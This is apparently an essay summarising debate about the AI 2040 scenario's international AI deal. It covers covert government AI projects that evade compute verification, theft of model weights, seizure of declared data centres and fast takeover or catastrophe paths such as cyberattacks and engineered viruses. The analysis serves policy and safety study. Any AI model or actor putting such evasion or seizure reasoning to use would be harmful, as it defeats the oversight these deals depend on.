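Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says that under the plan, everyone could see what an AI company's researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment those researchers can run. Only the model weights, customer data and a few other secrets would stay protected. The post, written by a METR employee, favors the idea because outsiders could check whether companies follow safety rules, but warns that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. Taken literally, the right to run experiments would also ease a hidden project's worst shortage, though everyone else could watch the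 tests.

AI 2040 proposes that declared developers advance mainly by adding chips, because a hidden project can copy methods but not hardware. Suppose the declared developers raise their effective compute a hundredfold. The hidden project gains nothing if the increase comes from chips alone, but if it comes from published methods that work at any scale, the hidden project's 500,000 chips can do what 50 million did before.

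Publication is supposed to help with this as well. A company that must share every discovery has less reason to pay for research, so methods should improve more slowly. One reader thought AI 2040 overstates this effect, because the first company to use a discovery still gains from being early. The group would also like to know how to encourage methods that work only at large scale, which would help declared developers but be useless to a small project. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many past improvements were of this kind.

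More declared chips would not stop a hidden project from training a dangerous successor, and any published method that works on small clusters would help the project. A reader worried that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous, in which case nobody would need a hidden data centre.

One commenter proposed secrecy instead. Only people with security clearances could do advanced AI research, and Chinese officials would be permanently present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that the two governments are also the parties best able to run hidden projects. If someone in a monitored laboratory found an extremely efficient method, both governments would know it, and each could use it without telling the other. The first commenter agreed that this would be very bad news and hoped only that secrecy would delay the discovery.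 Keeping research from the public would stop small groups from copying it, but the main concern under the deal is that a signatory would use it in a hidden project.

### A method that needs far less compute

Everything so far assumes that a hidden project follows roughly the same path as the declared developers. Several readers asked what would happen if it found a different one.

One of them based the argument on the human brain, using an estimate that it performs about one petaFLOP, or 10¹⁵ operations, per second. The quoted median of 1.5 million H100e supplies at least 1.5 million times that. A project that knew how to simulate a brain could run one at 100 times normal speed and give it 25 years of upbringing in three months. It could then train 10,000 copies in different subjects, which would take a million petaFLOP per second, about two-thirds of the project's capacity. The estimate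 for the brain is rough, but even if it is 100 times too low, the project could run more than a hundred such minds at that speed.

So the hardware would be sufficient if the method existed. An author replied that sudden design improvements that need far less compute than the frontier uses seem rare. People have long been able to think about brain-like designs without success, which suggests the problem is hard. The author would worry more if there were reason to expect much more work on such designs under the deal, and allowed that advances in neuroscience might make them easier.

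The scenario provides such a reason. From the mid-2030s, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems work on science and medicine, and some of them would presumably study the brain. The deal could limit what they investigate, but it would be hard to forbid neuroscience under a plan that promises cures for most diseases. The reply is persuasive for the early 2030s but less so for later years.

### Starting the deal later

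In reply to a reader, one of AI 2040's authors wrote that hidden projects become "much more worrying" if governments delay and the deal starts deep into an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI systems can take over all the programming at an AI company. The author thinks the risk from hidden projects looks manageable at that point, and that an earlier start would be better still.

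Starting later helps a hidden project because it begins with better models and methods. It has less research left to do, and more of its labour is already automated.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In the scenario, an American president chooses the deal in 2028 or 2029, and the parties have the machinery in place by 2030. If his median is right, the deal would start after the point at which AI 2040 says hidden projects become much more dangerous.

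The same reasoning applies to models that the declared developers build while the deal is in force. The baffled reader asked why the hidden project still lacks expert-level AI in the late 2030s, when companies around the world have been selling it for years. The project could get expert-level AI at once by stealing a declared model. In the Chinese branch, as that reader understood the dates, the project needs only about a year to go from expert-level AI to superintelligence, so a theft in 2035 might save it most of a decade.

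The authors rely on security at the declared sites to prevent model theft. According to Alexander, the network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. The authors say the security of model weights needs more research, and they think it is fairly important to the plan that both sides can eventually agree on whether theft is possible. They also want better limits on what a project could learn by distilling declared models.

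### Destroying the chips instead

The most instructive exchange about size began when a reader asked why governments with the political will for this deal wouldn't dismantle the chip industry. The reader suggested that they could destroy much of the existing stock of chips, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment used to build those machines, and disperse the engineers. If the agreement later collapsed, the reader argued, rebuilding everything and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate a new agreement. The reader also trusted governments to control physical objects such as factories and machines more than to regulate ideas.

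One author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but saw a problem. A hidden project with 100,000 GPUs would confer little geostrategic advantage under Plan A, but it might confer a substantial one in a world without an AI industry. The author imagined a 2040 in which the economy has recovered, people have learned to live without computers, and talks about restarting AI development drag on without result. By then the hidden project has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient as they were in 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that. The group has a model of such situations, and the author did not think the answer was obvious either way.

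Tom Davidson writes in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the world's compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The table applies this growth to the 200 million H100e of 2029 and shows the change in percentages. Its last row assumes, for illustration, that governments leave a million H100e in use.

| Declared compute | Share held by 100,000 hidden H100e | Share held by 500,000 hidden H100e |
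|---|---|---|
| 200 million H100e (2029) | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 20 billion H100e (Plan A, 2033) | 0.0005% | 0.0025% |
| 2 trillion H100e (Plan A, 2040) | 0.000005% | 0.000025% |
| 1 million H100e (industry dismantled) | 10% | 50% |

The reader was not convinced that anyone would attempt a hidden project. The reader argued that if countries were willing to blow up their own chip factories, the American and Chinese governments would both be afraid of AI, and nobody else could hide 100,000 GPUs. The reader also thought it more than 70% likely that spies would find such a project and that other countries would then bomb it.

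Another participant rejected the argument from fear. In simple models with two players, each country can always gain power by building AI slightly more capable than the level that is best for both. Governments that consider AI very dangerous would agree on a lower limit, but each would still have a reason to exceed it. When someone objected that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating, the participant agreed, but called this a separate reason from fear, which determines where governments set the limit. Whether they respect it depends on honour and inspection.

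The reader also believed that most GPUs break after about five years of use, and asked how a hidden project would replace them once the factories were gone. This is a serious problem for any plan that takes more than a decade. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed every year, only about 11,000 of 100,000 would still work after ten years. Over that decade, the project would get less than half the computation it would get if no chips failed. The 500,000 H100e in the Chinese branch would shrink to about 22,000 in fourteen years, so that project would need a continuing supply of new chips.

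Even with those losses, 100,000 H100e would perform about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in ten years, roughly four times the central estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Destroying the rest of the world's chips would not raise that total, and could make the hidden chips less useful by cutting off spare parts and new ideas.

Under Plan A, governments spend enormous sums on defences against engineered diseases, cyberattacks and AI persuasion, much of it on work done by AI systems running on declared chips. A hidden model that could cause a catastrophe in a world without advanced AI might achieve much less against those defences.

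Some critics prefer a compromise in which governments heavily restrict the supply of chips but let AI methods improve. One supporter thought this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project concedes that such a rule would be easier to enforce than its own proposal, but a hidden project would then face smaller rivals and could copy more of what they learned.

### What a hidden system would have to build

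The reader who proposed dismantling the industry argued that even if the project succeeded in building the world's most capable AI, that would not be enough to dominate the world. Unless the AI could make invincible weapons in a basement, it would have to use robots to build more robots, then chip factories and armies of drones. In a world without advanced computing or robotics, other countries would see the construction and bomb it.

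This argument is strong when the concern is a decisive lead, because other governments get a second chance to detect the project when it has to turn intelligence into military power. They might miss the data centre for ten years and still respond to the factories in time, provided they could act faster than the factories grew.

It applies less to attacks that need no industry. A model that can break into hardened computer systems can do damage from the hidden site, and a small laboratory might be enough to make a dangerous virus. The attack could be the first visible sign of such a project. A government seeking power would also have less need to build anything in secret if the equipment already existed in the open.

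### Seizing declared chips

That is why the same reader considered Plan A more vulnerable to hidden projects than a world with no chip industry. A government that had secretly built a superior AI could use it to plan the capture of a few percent of the declared data centres, then run the AI there and connect it to the robots and drones that the booming economy had already produced.

Compute grows so much in the scenario that capturing even a small share of it would be a large gain for a hidden project. One percent of the 20 billion H100e in 2033 is 200 million, as much as the whole world had in 2029. Capturing 3% would give a project of 500,000 H100e about 1,200 times its original compute.

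Davidson's criticism concerns an open collapse of the deal, but the danger has the same source. He compares the declared chips to dry tinder because hardware accumulates under the deal and could make an intelligence explosion much faster if governments stopped restraining it. According to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an explosion would be 25 times as fast if the deal failed in 2033, with a year's progress taking two weeks, and about 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040, with a year's progress taking less than a day. These figures imply a fivefold gain in speed for every tenfold increase in compute, slightly less than the AI Futures Project's sixfold figure.

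A commenter replied that more chips would not speed up every step. For example, researchers might have to wait a week to see whether an attempt worked, however much compute they had. The 600-fold figure is therefore probably too high, but even a 60-fold speedup would produce a year's progress in about six days.

The remedy in the AI 2040 scenario is a threat to destroy data centres if a party breaks the deal, called mutually assured compute destruction. It would work against a seizure only if the other side noticed within days and was willing to strike. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for covering the monitoring and the threat of destruction in detail but including no procedures for making decisions. If officials needed months to agree that a violation had occurred, a hidden project that had seized enough chips might already have finished.

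Inspectors would also have to watch for smaller diversions inside the declared sites. One reader quotes the plan as aiming for 99.99% confidence that the parties have verified 99.9% of the compute. The unverified 0.1% would be 200,000 H100e in 2029 and 20 million by 2033, which is forty times the size of the hidden project in the Chinese branch. To keep the unverified compute in 2033 down to the size of that project, inspectors would have to verify 99.9975% of the total.
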